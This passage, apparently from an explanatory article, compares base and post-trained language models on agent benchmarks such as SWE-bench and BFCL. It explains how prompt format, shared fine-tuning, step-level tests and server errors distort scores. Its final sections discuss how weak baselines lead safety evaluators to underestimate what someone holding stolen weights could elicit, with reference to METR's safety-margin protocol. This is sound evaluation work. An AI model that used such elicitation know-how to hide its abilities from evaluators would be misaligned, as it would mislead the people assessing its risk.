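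| Base, JSON, three opening steps (100 tasks) | Qin and colleagues | 4.3 |
| Base, task statement only | Yu and colleagues | 20.2 |
| Base, Markdown and XML, no opening steps (100 tasks) | Qin and colleagues | 24.0 |
| Base, Markdown and XML, three opening steps | Qin and colleagues | 34.2 |
| Base, fine-tuned on 70,000 examples | Qin and colleagues | 37.5 |
| Base, fine-tuned on 16.8 billion tokens | Yu and colleagues | 61.2 |
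| Official post-trained version, SWE-agent | Qin and colleagues | 49.4 |
| Official post-trained version, published score | Yu and colleagues | 69.2 |

The gain from post-training is 49 points in Yu's comparison and 15 in Qin's. The base model in Yu's comparison had hardly any help. Qin's figure is probably too low, because only the base model received opening steps and the post-trained version scored about 20 points below its published result. Qin and colleagues call their comparison descriptive, since the two versions ran under different protocols.

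In the run records, the base model tested its code in 86% of runs, compared with 97% for the post-trained version. But it made a valid new edit after a failed test only 32% of the time, compared with 64%, and formally submitted its work in 21% of runs, compared with 52%. Much of the difference therefore lay in recovering from errors and submitting the work.

A model can make valid tool calls and still fail most tasks. In pretraining, a model from Qin's team went from 79.8% valid tool calls after the first stage to 97.1% after the second. By the formula above, the share of 20-step runs without an invalid call would rise from about 1% to 55%. Yet the second checkpoint solved only 10.2% of the tasks. The next stage added longer contexts and records of agent runs, and the score rose to 27.3%, although the share of valid calls had little room left to rise.

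### Giving every model the same agent training

Yandex fine-tunes all the base models it compares on the same agent dataset before testing them, which avoids most of the prompting problem. It reports that reinforcement learning would raise the scores further, but that important differences are already visible after fine-tuning.

The shared training left Yandex's two checkpoints nearly equal on BFCL, with 67.8% for the earlier one and 69.2% for the later one. BFCL is the function-calling test on which Rank and colleagues found that few-shot base models averaged 1.7%. The later checkpoint's lead was larger on VitaBench, where a model deals with users and services (23.6% to 15.7%), and largest on SWE-bench Verified, at 23.2 points. This fits the idea that small improvements per step add up over a long task, though the tests also differ in other ways.

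The result still depends on the data the tester chooses. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) found large differences in performance when it fine-tuned one base model on different datasets. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached 37.5% after training on one team's data and 61.2% after training on the other's, although the amount of training differed greatly and the testing programs may have differed too.

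Shared training doesn't help every model equally. In Qin's tests, it raised the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4 by about 12 points each, but raised those of the two Qwen3.5 models by only about 3. The four models stayed in the same order, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 27 points to 19.

### Testing one step at a time

Yandex also built tests of individual steps from agent runs for base models that can't complete a whole task. In *APTBench*, the model similarly sees the beginning of a run and has to choose the next plan or write the next command, usually after three demonstrations. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) adds questions about choosing a tool and filling in its parameters. Errors can't accumulate in these tests because every question starts from a prewritten history.

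Format can still distort the scores. The base version of GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, scored zero on writing the next command in a software repair, while its smaller relative GLM-4.5-Air scored 27.0% and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 17.8%. The zero is almost certainly a failure of format or answer extraction. The questions have faults too. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions and judged that 43% didn't have exactly one correct answer. One of these had two identical options, but only one counted as right.

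Yu's team proposes a test that checks the model's work by running it. They replay a strong model's successful run and rerun the task's tests after every code change to find the first step at which they pass. The base model takes over just before that step and has three steps to finish. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which solved nothing when it had to start from the beginning, solved 68% of 98 SWE-bench tasks this way within eight attempts. It can write working repairs, so its earlier failure is weak evidence about its programming ability. But the strong model had already investigated the problem and might have made most of the necessary changes.

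Getting a base model to produce even one valid action took careful prompting. When the prompt ended with a label for a tool call, one base model continued in prose 48% of the time, and in more than half of those cases it invented a tool's output or a user's message. In a small trial, supplying the opening characters of the action raised the share of readable actions from 27% to 50%. At 50% per step, about one 20-step run in a million would have a readable action at every step.

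Server problems can also cause false failures. One model scored zero because its server was overloaded and the test program counted missing responses as failed attempts. When the researchers ran it again, it scored 34.7%.

Single-step tests may also miss some of what post-training adds. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Given the same partly completed programming tasks, the trained version chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it did so 67.3% of the time and went on to complete 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. A test that always starts from a correct history would show almost none of this improvement. The trained version's advantage also shrank, and on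 some tasks reversed, when the step limit was tight.

Papers on agents often use "base" for whatever model the training started from. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. The paper reports that reinforcement learning let this model answer questions it had failed in all 64 attempts. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the trained model gained five and lost one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Even a clearer result would show the effect of a second round of post-training, not the difference between a pretrained model and a post-trained one.

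### What a weak baseline hides from a safety evaluation

Safety evaluators need to know what a model could do if someone worked hard to use it. METR's proposed evaluation protocol therefore adds a safety margin for later improvements by the developer or by reckless or malicious people, particularly if they steal the weights.

A weak baseline makes post-training look like the source of nearly all the ability. A developer who saw 0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and 80.6% for its post-trained version might conclude that only the second needs protection, even though someone who holds the base weights doesn't have to use the evaluator's prompt. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a better format alone raised the score from 4% to 33%, and fine-tuning raised it to 61%. Repeated attempts also help when successes are easy to recognise. The same base model solved 56% of the tasks at least once in eight runs.

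For this purpose, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it. What matters is whether someone with the weights could afford the training. A few-shot score is then only a lower limit on the risk, and evaluators should also test a competently fine-tuned version. This is a stronger reason for METR's advice than the 25-point gap itself. (The tasks in these studies measure general agent skills, so they give no direct estimate of how much a dangerous ability would improve.)

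The size of the safety margin also depends on which model the evaluator starts from. For a poorly prompted base model, the margin has to cover everything that post-training could add. A smaller margin may be enough if the model is already well tuned, and METR's further gain of 8 points is some evidence for that. But METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which limited the methods it could use. Someone with the weights would not have that limit, and METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.
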